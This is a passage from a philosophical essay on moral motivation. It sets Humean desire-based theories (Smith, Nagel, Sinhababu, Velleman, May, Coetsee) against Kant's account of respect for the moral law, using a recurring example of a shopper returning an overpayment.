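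A desire of this kind need not feel like anything, and the person who has it may even deny having it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith describes a man who goes out of his way each morning to buy his newspaper at a stand where he can see himself in the mirrors behind the counter. He could buy the same paper on his direct route to work. He would indignantly deny that he goes there to look at his reflection, but he would stop going if the owner took the mirrors down. Smith concludes that he wants to look at himself. Hume thought of passions as perceptions. Smith keeps Hume's claim that action requires them but not the claim that people feel them, so the man's report that he felt nothing is not evidence that he lacked a desire in Smith's sense.

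David Sobel and David Copp, in *Against Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire* (2001), describe beliefs and desires that don't behave as Smith says. A gambler keeps believing that his number will come up tonight although he has never won, and a fan stops wanting her team to win as soon as it starts losing. By Smith's test, the gambler's belief looks like a desire and the fan's desire looks like a belief. A Humean can repair the test by asking what would count as a mistake. The gambler's belief is mistaken if another number comes up, while a desire for victory isn't mistaken just because the team loses.

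A more serious objection concerns the third premise. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that some philosophers believe in "besires", single states that represent the world as beliefs do and motivate as desires do. The shopper's thought "I ought to give this back" might be one. Smith replies that no state could tend both to disappear and to persist when someone sees that the world doesn't match it. But finding the note still in a pocket gives the shopper no reason to give up the thought. The thought could therefore be sensitive to the truth about what the shopper ought to do, as a belief is, and still motivate the shopper to return the note. Humeans usually answer that severely depressed people can keep such a belief and lose all motivation to act on it, which suggests that the belief and the motivation were separate from the start.

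### Desires that follow from reasons

Thomas Nagel had already granted, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), that a desire accompanies every intentional action, but he denied that the desire always helps to explain the action. Some desires, like hunger, simply come over people. Nagel calls others *motivated desires*, which people have "arrived at by decision and after deliberation". For example, a hungry person who finds the fridge empty comes to want to go shopping, and hunger explains that desire. Nagel asks whether another desire always explains a motivated one.

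Philippa Foot, who adopted Nagel's argument, gave the example of a man who goes shopping today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. He certainly wants to avoid hunger, but on Nagel's view we can say so simply because the prospect of hunger moves him. The desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of his being moved and does not itself move him. Nagel would say the same of the shopper who went back to give the shop its money. That shopper wanted the shop to have the money only in the sense that the shopper went back because it belonged to the shop.

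In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden traces the influence of this short passage on Foot, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy, and thinks they all relied on a bad argument. Nagel moves from the claim that the desire follows logically from a description of the action to the claim that the desire is only a shadow of that description. That inference is invalid. If a man has sunburn, it follows that he was in the sun, but the sun still caused the burn. Pigden concludes that Nagel refutes at most one poor argument for the Humean theory, and only if the everyday notion of desire is not a causal one.

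Pigden is right that the passage doesn't show that desires are idle. But Smith's three premises leave open Nagel's question about where the desire came from. They imply that the shopper had a desire while walking back. The Humean theory also requires that no belief or reasoning could have supplied that desire by itself. Philip Pettit complained in his reply, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith had neither highlighted nor settled the central issue between the two sides.

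A year later Smith largely agreed that the issue lay elsewhere. He still thought Nagel was wrong to say that a belief could *motivate* a desire, because only a state with a goal can motivate anything. But beliefs can explain other beliefs without being motives for them. Someone who believes that it is Sunday and that the shop shuts on Sundays concludes that the shop is shut, but we would not call the first two beliefs motives for the third. Beliefs might explain a desire in the same way. Nagel's example is a person who realises that their heel is on a man's gouty toe and at once wants to move their heel. Davidson thought people explaining this case take for granted a background desire not to cause pain. Smith thought everyday talk was too unsystematic to show whether the person had such a desire.

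### A trivial claim or a substantive one

Smith's conclusion also depends on a very broad notion of desire. Philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any mental state that motivates, according to PhilPapers. Hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith accommodates them by restating the Humean theory in terms of "pro-attitudes", Davidson's word for the whole class.

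G. F. Schueler, in *Desire* (1995), argues that the word "desire" is ambiguous. In the broad sense, it covers any pro-attitude, and people have a pro-attitude towards whatever they do on purpose. Desires proper are a narrower class, such as cravings, urges, hopes and yens. Someone who dreads a residents' meeting, but goes because it is their turn to take the minutes, can truthfully say that they had no desire to go. They had a pro-attitude towards going, since they went on purpose, but it may have been the belief that they were responsible for the minutes. On Schueler's account, a belief of this kind can override desires proper when a person deliberates, but desire in the broad sense cannot conflict with something else in this way.

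Humeans therefore face a dilemma. If "desire" covers every motivational state, their claim is nearly trivial, as Qu said of Stroud's version, and leaves open whether a person incapable of pleasure and distress could have concern for reasons. If a desire must include some tendency to pleasure or displeasure, their claim is an important one about people like the shopper, but Smith's three premises don't support it, because having a goal doesn't obviously involve being disposed to enjoy reaching it.

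Smith's own view has since moved towards the richer notion. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he still holds that Hume was right about motivation, but he describes an intrinsic desire, or a desire for something for its own sake, as a combination of affective and motivational dispositions. A person who is disposed to be pleased when imagining some outcome should, if coherent, also be disposed to bring it about. But if the two dispositions go together only as a requirement of coherence, a person can have one without the other. A shopper might be disposed to return money but take no pleasure in the thought of its being back in the till. Smith could call this an incomplete desire, but the shopper would still return the money.

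### What hunger and kindness have in common

Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, defends a more substantive Humean theory. He claims that every action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other mental state. He also claims that reasoning can change what a person desires only if it starts from some desire. Nagel denies this second claim, and Smith's argument does not support it.

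In *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons* (2016), Sinhababu argues that moral motivation has the marks of ordinary desire. His opponent is McDowell, who says that a kind person perceives what a situation requires, and that this perception does not contain a separate desire resembling hunger. Sinhababu compares a hungry person looking at strawberries with a kind person looking at a pedestrian whose leg has been broken in an accident, and finds three similarities:

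- **Attention.** The hungry person thinks about how to get the strawberries, and the kind person about how to call an ambulance. Neither notices whether the birds are singing.
- **Pleasure and displeasure.** A slow queue makes the hungry person impatient, and a phone that takes a long time to start up makes the kind person impatient. A callous person doesn't care whether the phone has a signal.
- **Vividness.** Seeing the red of the strawberries strengthens the hungry person's desire, and hearing the pedestrian moan has a similar effect on the kind person. Hume said that a vivid idea of its object makes a passion more violent, and Sinhababu's examples fit this.

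McDowell's defenders can point out differences between hunger and kindness. For example, eating stops hunger, but nothing comparable stops kindness. Sinhababu replies that nothing comparable stops the desires for money and for victory either, and that a chess player who has just won doesn't expect the desire to win to return in four hours, as hunger does. His main argument is that the Humean can explain both hunger and kindness with desire alone, while McDowell needs desire to explain hunger and a special perceptual capacity to explain kindness.

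These marks are better evidence than the shopper's behaviour alone, because an observer could look for them separately, by seeing whether the shopper grew impatient in the queue at the till or minded finding the shop closed. If the marks were present, concern for reasons would be at least partly an affective state. But it is easier to picture a broken leg vividly than the fact that 20 pounds belongs to a shop. The shopper could imagine the cashier getting into trouble, and might then walk faster, but that would bring in a second reason. It is much less clear whether the thought of ownership alone affects people more strongly when they imagine it vividly.

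The marks also don't show where a desire came from. Someone who reasoned their way to a new desire to return the money would attend to the till and resent the queue just as much as someone who had wanted to be honest since childhood. Sinhababu's second claim therefore rests on an appeal to simplicity, as Qu's defence of Hume did, and a rationalist may doubt that a theory of motivation has to be as simple as possible.

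Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) gives a different account of desire, which he and Nomy Arpaly apply to morality in *In Praise of Desire* (2013). On this account, to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a *reward*, in the sense used by psychologists of learning. When the person perceives or thinks that the thing has come about, this contributes to a signal that strengthens the habits of mind and action that led to it. If the shopper wants shops to have what customers owe them, seeing the cashier put the note in the till will make the shopper a little more likely to do something similar next time, whether or not the sight is pleasant. Desires usually also move people to act and give pleasure when satisfied, but on this account neither effect makes a state a desire.

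On the reward theory, a desire is more than a disposition to act and need not involve any conscious feeling. It comes close to an affective state, because the reward signal marks an outcome as better or worse than the person expected and adjusts later behaviour. The theory also satisfies Qu's demand that Humeans identify desires by something besides the actions those desires explain. Its weak point is that it makes learning central to desire. It seems possible to imagine someone who could no longer learn from rewards but still longed for a friend's recovery, worked for it and rejoiced when it came. The theory implies that this person would not want the friend to recover.

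### A desire to act for reasons

If a Humean has to name the desire behind concern for reasons, the obvious choice is a desire to act in accordance with reasons. J. David Velleman proposes this in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), though his aim is to explain what makes an action a person's own. On the usual account, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement. Velleman thinks all this can happen without the person's taking part. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke increasingly sharp replies, and the two part in anger. Velleman later realises that his accumulated grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened his replies. His desires caused a decision, which caused his behaviour, yet it seems wrong to say that he decided to end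 the friendship.

Velleman says the agent's contribution is missing, which is to weigh motives as reasons and side with the better ones. He attributes this contribution to a desire to act in accordance with reasons. The desire adds its own force to whichever motive appears to provide the strongest reason.

In the invented scores for the shopper, the alarm about missing the bus has a strength of 8 when the doors open, and the attachment to honesty has a strength of 7, so the shopper boards. If the shopper also judges that the shop's ownership of the money is the stronger reason, and has a desire to act in accordance with reasons with a strength of 2, the total on the side of honesty is 9, and the shopper goes back to the till. If that desire had a strength of only 0.5, it would make no difference.

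Velleman's desire, then, is like other motives in that it has a certain strength and can be outweighed. But a person can't disown it and still assess their motives. People can step back from anger or ambition and ask whether it gives them a good reason to act. If they ask the same question about the desire to act on reasons, that desire is what makes them care about the answer.

Some philosophers object that such a standing desire would make people care about the wrong thing. Smith raised this objection in *The Moral Problem* to a general desire to do what is right. A good person helps someone in pain because of the pain, and Smith thought it would be a kind of fetishism to help only as a way of doing the right thing. Similarly, the shopper was thinking about whose money it was, not about being a person who acts on reasons. Humeans can answer with a distinction that Pettit and Smith drew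 in *Backgrounding Desire* (1990) and that Smith still uses. A background desire can cause a person to act while the person attends only to the consideration in the foreground. The desire Velleman describes also supports motives the person already has, so the shopper's attachment to honesty need not derive from it.

If nobody can be moved by anything without wanting to be, the shopper who recognises a reason to return the money also needs a desire to act on reasons before that reason can have any effect. The shopper might then seem to need a further desire to satisfy *that* desire, and so on in an endless regress. Lewis Carroll described a parallel regress in 1895. A tortoise accepts that *p* is true and that *p* implies *q*, but won't conclude that *q* is true until Achilles adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows. The tortoise accepts the new premise and asks for another. Adding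 premises can't help, because the tortoise lacks the disposition to draw the conclusion.

Smith discusses a failure of the same kind in action. A collector wants to own a Picasso and thinks he is looking at one, yet has no desire to buy it. His beliefs may all be true and his inferences between them sound, but he lacks the disposition to desire the means to his ends. A further desire to take the means to his ends wouldn't help, because he would have to apply that desire too. The regress stops once a desire disposes someone to act without first serving as a premise in their deliberation.

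This answer defends Velleman's view, but it also helps the rationalist. If people can have a disposition that takes them from a desire and a belief to a new desire, they might have another that takes them from the belief "I have reason to return this" to a desire to return it. Smith calls someone who holds this view a belief-rationalist. A desire-rationalist instead says that reason requires everyone to have a certain background desire, from which the new desire follows in the ordinary way. Smith sees little reason to prefer either view. Both can explain, for example, why rage or grief stops someone from responding to a reason, since these emotions can interfere with a disposition or suppress a desire.

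On the most widely held theory of desire, a person who is disposed to do whatever they believe reasons support thereby desires to act as reasons support. Concern for reasons is then a desire by definition, and a rationalist does not need to deny the desire that Velleman describes. The two views differ only if a desire involves something more, such as a readiness for pleasure and displeasure or a link to reward. A person could then have the disposition without the desire, and someone who thinks that nobody does would need evidence.

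### Moral beliefs without a prior desire

May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, argues that the evidence gives no reason to look for a prior desire in every case. May's example is a man who comes back from a meditation retreat having realised that he is rather a jerk. He boasts, steers conversations towards himself and rarely asks about anyone else's troubles. His new conviction makes him want to change. A Humean will say that he must have wanted to be a good person all along. May accepts that people often have such desires, but thinks that the conviction could produce the desire to change without one.

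Sinhababu would reply that only desires move people, direct their attention and make them enjoy the prospect of success. May denies that these features belong to desires alone. On May's reading, the brain's reward system helps us understand any state that represents an event as good or bad. The belief that smoking near children is wrong is such a state, but the belief that second-hand smoke causes cancer is not. Unlike desires, moral beliefs can be true or false, and so can be used in reasoning, but they present things favourably or unfavourably, as desires do.

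This reply has a gap, because a belief can represent an act as wrong without making the prospect of it unpleasant or unrewarding, just as someone can believe that a wine is excellent without liking wine. If moral beliefs engage the reward system whenever they motivate, May has a good case against the Humean theory but has also made moral motivation depend on something very like an affective state. If they can motivate without engaging it, the comparison with desire no longer explains how they motivate.

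May's own evidence on moral motivation also fits the Humean view well. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson, participants could flip a coin to decide whether they or someone else would get a benefit. Among those who flipped it, the result favoured the flipper about 90 per cent of the time, so some were clearly cheating. Yet the cheats tended to rate their conduct as moral, unlike participants who took the benefit without flipping. May infers that people want to be able to justify their actions to themselves, and counts this as a basic human concern alongside self-interest and care for others. That concern is a strong candidate for the standing desire that a Humean places behind moral action. The man back from the retreat presumably has it too, and it may be what turned his new opinion of himself into a wish to change. To rule out this explanation, May would need someone who lacked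 the concern but was still moved by a moral belief.

### Experiencing the force of a reason

In *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*, Coetsee thinks that both sides have neglected what it is like to recognise a reason. A shopper who loves steak but has just learned how farms treat animals may reach for the tofu without any appetite for it. The shopper experiences the animals' treatment as calling for this choice, with an authority that doesn't seem to depend on what the shopper wants. According to Coetsee, a person who has never had this kind of experience cannot appreciate anything as a moral reason.

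Coetsee supports this with several versions of an imaginary psychopath, Silas, who watches Tybalt injure Benvolio. In the first, Silas has a fixation on pain, like a fixation on popping purple balloons, and so wants Benvolio's pain to stop. He desires the right thing for its own sake, as Arpaly's theory of moral worth requires, but he doesn't see the pain as a reason. In the second, other people's pain makes Silas feel itchy, and he helps them in order to relieve his itch. In the third, a moral expert has taught him the correct moral theory. He infers that helping Benvolio is the moral thing to do, but this doesn't strike him as bearing on what to do.

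Silas lacks something in each case, but it may not be an experience. The itchy Silas would be just as happy with a pill that stopped the itch and left Benvolio in pain, so he differs from a kind person in what he is disposed to do. Coetsee stipulates that a further version of Silas has all the dispositions of a normal moral agent and only the wrong feelings. But if this Silas would refuse the pill, grieve over failure and defend his choice as other people do, it is much less obvious that he fails to appreciate the reason. A Humean will say that the Silas with the perfect theory lacks a desire, while a rationalist will say that he has only learned to apply the word "moral".

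The account can accommodate the shopper who returns the 20 pounds without feeling anything, because Coetsee does not require the experience on every occasion. Earlier experiences can give a person a way of representing reasons that still works when the experience is absent, much as people who have seen red can think about it in the dark. The experience also need not be an emotion, since Coetsee wants to allow that a stoic Kantian like Spock, the *Star Trek* character, could appreciate moral reasons. People would then feel a reason's authority in the sense of consciously experiencing it, though the experience may lack the emotional quality of a pang or a glow.

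Someone can feel this authority without being moved by it. Coetsee allows that an evil demon might experience Benvolio's pain as a call for help and keep refusing to answer. A person who does answer thereby comes to have a motivating desire to help. A Humean will ask why Silas's cousin Juliet, who also sees the injury, answers when the demon doesn't, and will suggest that she already cared about people in pain. Coetsee thinks the pain itself gives rise to Juliet's desire once she appreciates it as a reason. Her desire would then be what Nagel calls a motivated desire, and it would have begun in an experience. Moral motivation would depend on the capacity for that experience, as sentimentalists might hope, but the Humean theory would still be false.

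## Kant's account of respect for the moral law

Two centuries before Coetsee, Kant argued that recognising a moral requirement gives rise to a feeling, but he struggled to explain how. Ware (2014), in *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation*, quotes student notes from Kant's lectures, in which Kant says that someone who judges an action to be morally good is still "very far from doing this action". If the judgment does move the person to act, Kant says, that is moral feeling. But he thought nobody would ever grasp how the understanding, which can only judge, could give its judgment the power to move the will. He called this insight the philosopher's stone, after the substance alchemists hoped would turn base metals into gold.

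The difficulty comes partly from how Kant divided up the mind. *Kant and Hutcheson on the Psychology of Moral Motivation* (Walschots, 2024) explains that Kant recognised three basic capacities: cognition, which represents objects; desire, which brings objects about; and feeling, meaning pleasure and displeasure, which concerns only the person who has it. On Walschots's reading, people act when a cognition leads to a feeling and the feeling leads to a desire. This is easy to follow when the shopper smells bread, likes the smell and wants a loaf. It is much harder to follow when the shopper judges that 20 pounds should go back to the till, because Kant thought the principles behind such judgments come from reason alone, and it is hard to see what could be pleasant or unpleasant about a conclusion of pure reason.

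### Why feeling cannot come first

Kant once took Hutcheson's answer seriously. In an essay written in 1762, he said that Hutcheson and others had provided a starting point for "some excellent observations" about moral feeling, and he left open whether feeling or cognition determines the first principles of morality. By 1770 he had decided that people know moral concepts through the pure understanding. In a private note from about 1772, which Ware quotes, he wrote that moral feeling follows the moral concept and does not produce it. Hutcheson remained the sentimentalist Kant argued with. Walschots found only two places where Kant directly mentions Hume's moral philosophy, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality*, Kant never directly addresses Hume's arguments about reason and passion.

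In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant refuses to base morality on feeling because feelings differ endlessly in degree. They therefore cannot supply a common standard of good and evil, and nobody can validly judge for others by consulting their own. If the duty to return 20 pounds depended on how bad people felt about keeping it, the duty would be stronger for an anxious shopper than for an easy-going one. Hume had a partial answer, since he thought people correct their feelings by taking a general point of view.

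Kant, in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), also argues against those who think that people do their duty for the satisfaction it brings. A shopper can look forward to the satisfaction of having done right only if she already believes that it is right to return the money. She must therefore recognize the duty before she can expect the satisfaction. This is a good argument, but it doesn't apply to the best sentimentalists. Kolomý, in *Kant on Moral Feeling and Respect*, points out that Hutcheson himself had argued against the view that virtuous people act for such pleasures. Hume's calm attachment to honesty isn't a wish for later satisfaction either.

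### The footnote on respect

The *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* describes a merchant who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child. He may do so only because it is good for business. If so, in Kant's terms, his action conforms to duty but is not done *from* duty. Kant takes the same view of people who help others because they enjoy it. He then imagines a kind man whose grief has extinguished all his sympathy, but who still helps someone in distress because it is his duty. Kant says the man's action has genuine moral worth only when he helps from duty in this way.

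Inclinations are desires that come from what a person happens to like or need, and none of them moves this man. Kant says that only the moral law and respect for it are left to move him. The law requires people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. The shopper's principle might be to keep any money handed over by mistake, as long as the person who handed it over won't notice. The shopper would have to ask whether they could will everyone to do this, including the staff of the bank that handles the shopper's wages.

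In a footnote, Kant anticipates the objection that, after excluding feeling, he brings back an obscure feeling under the name "respect". He replies that respect is a feeling, but one "self-effected through a concept of reason" rather than received through outside influence. This distinguishes it from all the feelings that come down to inclination or fear. Respect is the effect of the law on a person, and the law's authority does not come from respect.

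Kant admits that respect resembles both fear and inclination. It resembles fear because the law binds people whether or not it suits them, and inclination because they impose the law on themselves through their own reason. Suppose a shopper who ought to return 20 pounds notices a security camera and fears arrest. The fear and the thought that the money should go back are both unwelcome, but the fear would go if the shopper learned that the camera was broken. The thought would remain, because it is a demand the shopper's own reason imposes.

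In the footnote, Kant also says that respect signifies "merely the consciousness" that one's will is subject to a law. That sounds like much less than a feeling, since people can be aware that a parking rule applies to them and feel nothing about it. Three years later, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant devoted a chapter to how this awareness affects a person.

### Self-love and self-conceit

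The chapter begins by claiming that an action has moral worth only if the law determines the will directly. If a person obeys only because a prior feeling made the law effective, the action fits the letter of the law but not its spirit. An incentive, in Kant's sense, is what moves the will of a being that does not follow reason automatically, so the law itself has to be the moral incentive. Kant says he cannot explain how the law can be an incentive, and he sets out to show only what must happen in the mind of someone for whom it is one.

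Kant first argues that all inclinations rest on feeling, and that whatever thwarts a feeling also affects feeling. The moral law checks inclinations that conflict with it, so anyone whom it moves against their inclinations must feel something that we can call pain. Kant believes that we can know this without consulting experience. He adds that it may be the only case in which we can work out, from a thought alone, that the thought will cause pleasure or displeasure.

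Kant distinguishes two kinds of self-regard. *Self-love* is a person's natural fondness for themselves, which makes them want their own desires satisfied. *Self-conceit* is a satisfaction with oneself that nothing has yet justified. Kant also describes it as self-love made into law, where a person treats their own wishes as settling what is right. Reason only limits self-love, allowing people to pursue what they want within the moral law, but it "strikes down" self-conceit altogether, because nobody can claim any personal worth before their will agrees with the law.

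Suppose the shopper thinks of spending the 20 pounds on dinner. Wanting dinner is self-love, and there is nothing wrong with it as long as the shopper pays with other money. Suppose the shopper also thinks that a hard week entitles them to a windfall. This is self-conceit, because the shopper is treating a wish as a right. If the shopper then sees that the money must go back, they will be disappointed to lose the dinner. They will also realise that a hard week never gave anyone a right to a shop's money, and feel small. Kant calls this second experience humiliation.

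Ware compares self-conceit to an optical illusion. The moon looks larger near the horizon, even to an astronomer who knows that it isn't. Likewise, people feel their desires before they think of duty, and the desires keep coming back, so satisfying them looks more important than it is. Ware therefore thinks that Kant's talk of striking down self-conceit is misleading, and that humiliation is closer to a painful discovery. The disappointed shopper merely doesn't get something, while the humiliated shopper reproaches themselves for having given their own wishes an authority that wishes don't have.

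### From humiliation to respect

So far the law has produced only displeasure, and displeasure at losing a dinner gives someone little reason to give the dinner up. Kant argues that the same event also has a positive side, partly because removing an obstacle to an activity helps that activity. In the invented scores for the shopper, alarm about the bus rises to 8 when the doors open and overcomes an attachment to honesty of 7. If the alarm fell to 6, honesty would prevail without having grown stronger. Kant similarly says that removing a counterweight gives the law relatively more weight, but he adds that this happens "in the judgement of reason". He therefore seems to mean that the shopper stops counting the bus as a justification, not just that the shopper feels less alarmed.

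Kant also argues that anything positive in itself that humbles people in their own eyes arouses their respect. The moral law is positive because it comes from their own reason. In submitting to it they obey themselves, which Kant says is elevating and amounts to a kind of self-approval.

Ware raises a difficulty about how these feelings could motivate anyone. A driver who wants to speed, for example, sees a police officer and slows down. The driver is frustrated, but only after deciding to slow down, so the frustration cannot explain the decision. The shopper's disappointment about dinner would come too late in the same way. Ware answers that humiliation and elevation are both about the person's own rational nature. Shoppers who see that they freely gave their wishes too much authority also see that they are free to act on something else. This discovery raises them in their own estimation,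 and Ware thinks the resulting self-respect can move them to act.

Kant's example fits this account well. A man knows that he has wronged someone he dislikes, and nobody else knows it. He confesses and offers to make amends despite his vanity, selfishness and dislike, and discovers that he doesn't depend on his inclinations. The shopper who went back without a pang fits less well, because the shopper never thought about dinner or about having a claim to a windfall. Ware considers the objection that few people can remember being humiliated by the moral law, and replies that Kant was working out what any being with reason and feeling must undergo, not what people usually report. But if everyone must undergo it, the shopper must too. A defender of Kant could say that the humbling happened years ago and left a settled respect, or that it happened on the pavement and was too faint to notice. The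 second reply is the same as Hume's explanation of calm passions, and it needs independent evidence just as much.

Kant is more convincing about respect for other people, which most people have experienced. He says that horses can inspire love and volcanoes fear, but only persons inspire respect. A man may bow to a great lord without respecting him, yet before a humble, plain man whose honesty exceeds his own, Kant writes, "my mind bows whether I choose it or not". The plain man's conduct proves that people can obey the law, which exposes the failure of anyone who hasn't. That is why people look for faults in those they respect, even the dead. A shopper who kept the 20 pounds and heard that a colleague had walked three miles to return five might well feel both admiration and a wish to find something wrong with the colleague.

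For Kant, respect for a person is respect for the law that the person exemplifies. In the *Treatise*, Hume instead treats respect for others as a mixture of love and humility, which arises when people compare themselves with someone they admire. His account also predicts the painful admiration and the search for faults, without relying on a moral law.

### "Morality itself" as a motive

In a central sentence of his chapter, Kant calls respect "morality itself subjectively considered as a motive" and denies that it is a motive to morality. "Motive" is Thomas Abbott's translation of *Triebfeder*, which later translators usually translate as "incentive".

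Kant denies that respect is a motive *to* morality, meaning a want that a person already has and can satisfy by acting morally. Hume's man without gratitude has such a motive in his self-hatred, and he would stop behaving well if he could cure it with a pill. For Kant, the law objectively requires the shopper to return the money, and respect is that same requirement considered subjectively, as an incentive for this shopper, who also has a bus to catch. The shopper does not return the money in order to have the feeling or to get rid of it.

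The shopper, however, was thinking about who owned the money, not about any law. Kant's reply in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* is that ordinary people do not think of the moral principle in its abstract, universal form, but use it all the time as their standard of judgment. On this view, someone who takes the shop's ownership of the money as decisive, whatever they would like to do with it, is already treating the principle as a law.

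Kant does not consistently treat respect as the same thing as the moral law's influence on a person. In the same chapter, he also says that the law produces a feeling "conducive to the influence of the law on the will". His interpreters still disagree about whether respect helps to motivate people or only accompanies their motivation.

### What kind of feeling respect is

In a note to the preface of the same book, Kant defines pleasure as the idea that an object or action agrees with "the subjective conditions of life". He defines desire as a being's capacity to make things real through its ideas of them, and life as the ability to act on that capacity. To take pleasure in something is therefore to represent it as suiting oneself and one's powers of action. Ware gives the example of someone who enjoys a glass of wine. The pleasure concerns how the wine suits the drinker, so it is not a property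 of the wine.

Kant points out that his definition leaves open whether pleasure always comes before desire. Something else might sometimes determine what a person wants, and pleasure might follow. His account of respect depends on this possibility, and he distinguishes two kinds of feeling by what comes first. Pleasure is *pathological* if a person must feel it first in order to obey the law, and moral if the person must recognise the law first in order to feel it. By "pathological" he means that the pleasure comes from being affected through the senses. Two shoppers might feel exactly the same glow at the till, though one went back to get the glow and the other feels it because of having done what was right. Kant would call the first glow pathological and the second moral.

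Kant's descriptions of respect seem inconsistent. He says that its unpleasant side is pathological, like every influence on feeling, but that respect as a whole is "practical" because of its source. He also says that the law causes pain, but a few pages later that respect counts as neither pleasure nor pain. These remarks are easier to reconcile if respect is a complex state in which a person represents the law both as opposed to their self-love and as their own.

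Respect is affective and not merely motivational, because a bare disposition to obey would not involve any agreement or disagreement with the subject's life. Kant also seems to think that people consciously feel respect, at least when they meet a person who deserves it. He says they can refuse to show it but "cannot help feeling it inwardly".

The shopper who reports feeling nothing would not have worried Kant much, because he held that nobody can see far enough into their own heart to be certain that even one of their actions had a purely moral motive. He adds that many people who have led blameless lives were merely lucky enough to escape temptation. Introspection therefore can't rule out respect, but it also can't establish that respect, rather than some hidden inclination, brought the shopper back to the till.

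### What nobody can explain

Kant never claimed to explain how reason alone can move the will. The *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* says that if beings with senses are to will what reason alone prescribes, reason must be able to produce in them a feeling of pleasure in doing their duty. But it also says we cannot possibly understand how a mere thought, with nothing sensory in it, could produce such a feeling. We learn about causes only from experience, which only shows us one object of experience acting on another, and pure reason is not an object of experience. The later *Critique of Practical Reason* calls the question of how a law can by itself determine the will "an insoluble problem", and says it is the same problem as how free will is possible.

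Hume held that we can learn what causes what only from experience. Kant accepts this and uses it to defend his account. A critic who says that reason *cannot* produce a feeling claims to know something about reason's causal powers that nobody can know. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks rational motivation is impossible, but a weaker one to someone who merely sees no need to believe in it. A Humean will say that if passions can account for what people do, there is no point in adding a cause that nobody can observe or explain.

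Kant believes that people are free because they are aware of being bound by the moral law, whatever they happen to want. He imagines a ruler who orders a man, on pain of death, to give false evidence against an innocent person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he will admit at once that he could. Kant concludes that the man knows he is free because he knows what he ought to do. A Humean can accept the man's answer and explain it by his attachment to honesty, which he can imagine outweighing his fear of death. Kant's chapter on incentives does not settle this disagreement, because he assumes from the start that the law by itself moves people and explains what they must feel if it does.

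### Moral feeling in the later ethics

In 1797 Kant listed four natural capacities through which the thought of duty affects people: moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and respect for oneself. He defines moral feeling as a susceptibility to pleasure or displeasure merely from being aware that one's action agrees or conflicts with duty. Nobody can have a duty to acquire it, because a person without it could not be conscious of any obligation, including an obligation to acquire it. Kant thinks that everyone has it, since anyone wholly without it would be "morally dead", and that people have a duty only to cultivate it. He objects to the British sentimentalists' term "moral sense" because senses such as sight provide knowledge of objects, and moral feeling provides no knowledge, even of what one's duty is.

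In the same passage, Kant says that every choice proceeds from the thought of a possible action to the deed through a feeling of pleasure or displeasure.

He also says that these capacities exist before a person has any thought of duty, but that people become conscious of them only as an effect of the moral law. Goy, in *Virtue and Sensibility*, resolves this by distinguishing the capacity from the feelings it makes possible. People have the capacity from the beginning but have the feelings only once they are aware of the law, much as someone can be ticklish before anyone has tickled them.

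Scholars disagree about whether moral feeling here is the same as the respect of the earlier books. Goy treats moral feeling and respect as two of four separate capacities. Paul Guyer identifies the earlier respect with moral feeling and takes the later "respect" to be something new, self-respect. Kolomý argues that Kant had a single feeling in mind throughout, because Kant says of each that people need it to think of any duty at all. On Kolomý's account, Kant lists respect separately only because earlier moralists had made self-esteem the basis of people's duties to themselves, and he wanted to say what self-esteem really was.

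Ido Geiger objects that moral feeling concerns a particular action while respect concerns the law. Kolomý answers this well by arguing that people normally encounter the law only when they ask whether they may do some particular thing, as the shopper might ask about keeping the change. A harder objection is that respect always mixes the unpleasant with the uplifting, while Kant defines moral feeling as pleasure when an action agrees with duty and displeasure when it doesn't. Kolomý accepts that this objection is legitimate and suggests that the definition is a loose phrase left over from the British sentimentalists. This answer is awkward because it sets aside Kant's opening definition of the feeling in dispute.

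The definition may also fit the shopper's case better than the earlier account, in which a person is humbled and then exalted. The shopper would be much more likely to notice those feelings than the slight, unnoticed pleasure and displeasure that Carruthers finds in nearly all decisions, which the definition allows for.

### Feeling as source and feeling as effect

Kant and Hume both think moral motivation involves a feeling, and they may even agree that reason never moves people without one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the crucial difference is that Kant thinks pure reason can produce a motivating feeling and Hume doesn't. On Hume's account, the shopper's action comes from an attachment to honesty that existed before the cashier made the mistake. The shopper uses reasoning only to work out what honesty involves in this case. On Kant's account, the shopper recognises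 that the money must go back, and this recognition produces the feeling. In this way, respect resembles one of Nagel's motivated desires, which people have because they see a reason.

Hume treats the sense of duty as a substitute for missing kindness or gratitude, whereas Kant holds that only actions done from duty have moral worth. Kant nevertheless doubts whether anyone has ever acted from duty alone.

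Kant's respect is a special feeling for moral requirements, which hold whatever a person wants, so it covers only part of our concern for reasons. The student who stays in to revise has a prudential reason, and Kant traces prudence to the wish for happiness, in which people combine all their inclinations. He and Hume largely agree about her case.

In 1797 Kant wrote that everyone has a natural susceptibility to being moved by the thought of duty, and has it before any such thought occurs to them. A Humean might object that this looks very like the standing desire that Humeans place behind moral action. Kant would answer that the susceptibility has no aim of its own. It does not make people want anything until they have judged what they ought to do, and he thinks they reach this judgment by reason. Hume denies that reason alone can reach it, so for him the feeling has no purely rational judgment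 to follow.

Kant's and Hume's accounts suggest different ways a shopper might come to think that keeping small overpayments matters. Kant's account fits a shopper who was persuaded by an argument and only then began to mind keeping the money, while Hume's fits one who felt uneasy first and found the argument later. A Humean can still say that the argument persuaded the first shopper only because that shopper already cared about being fair.

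## Whether respect moves the will or only accompanies the decision

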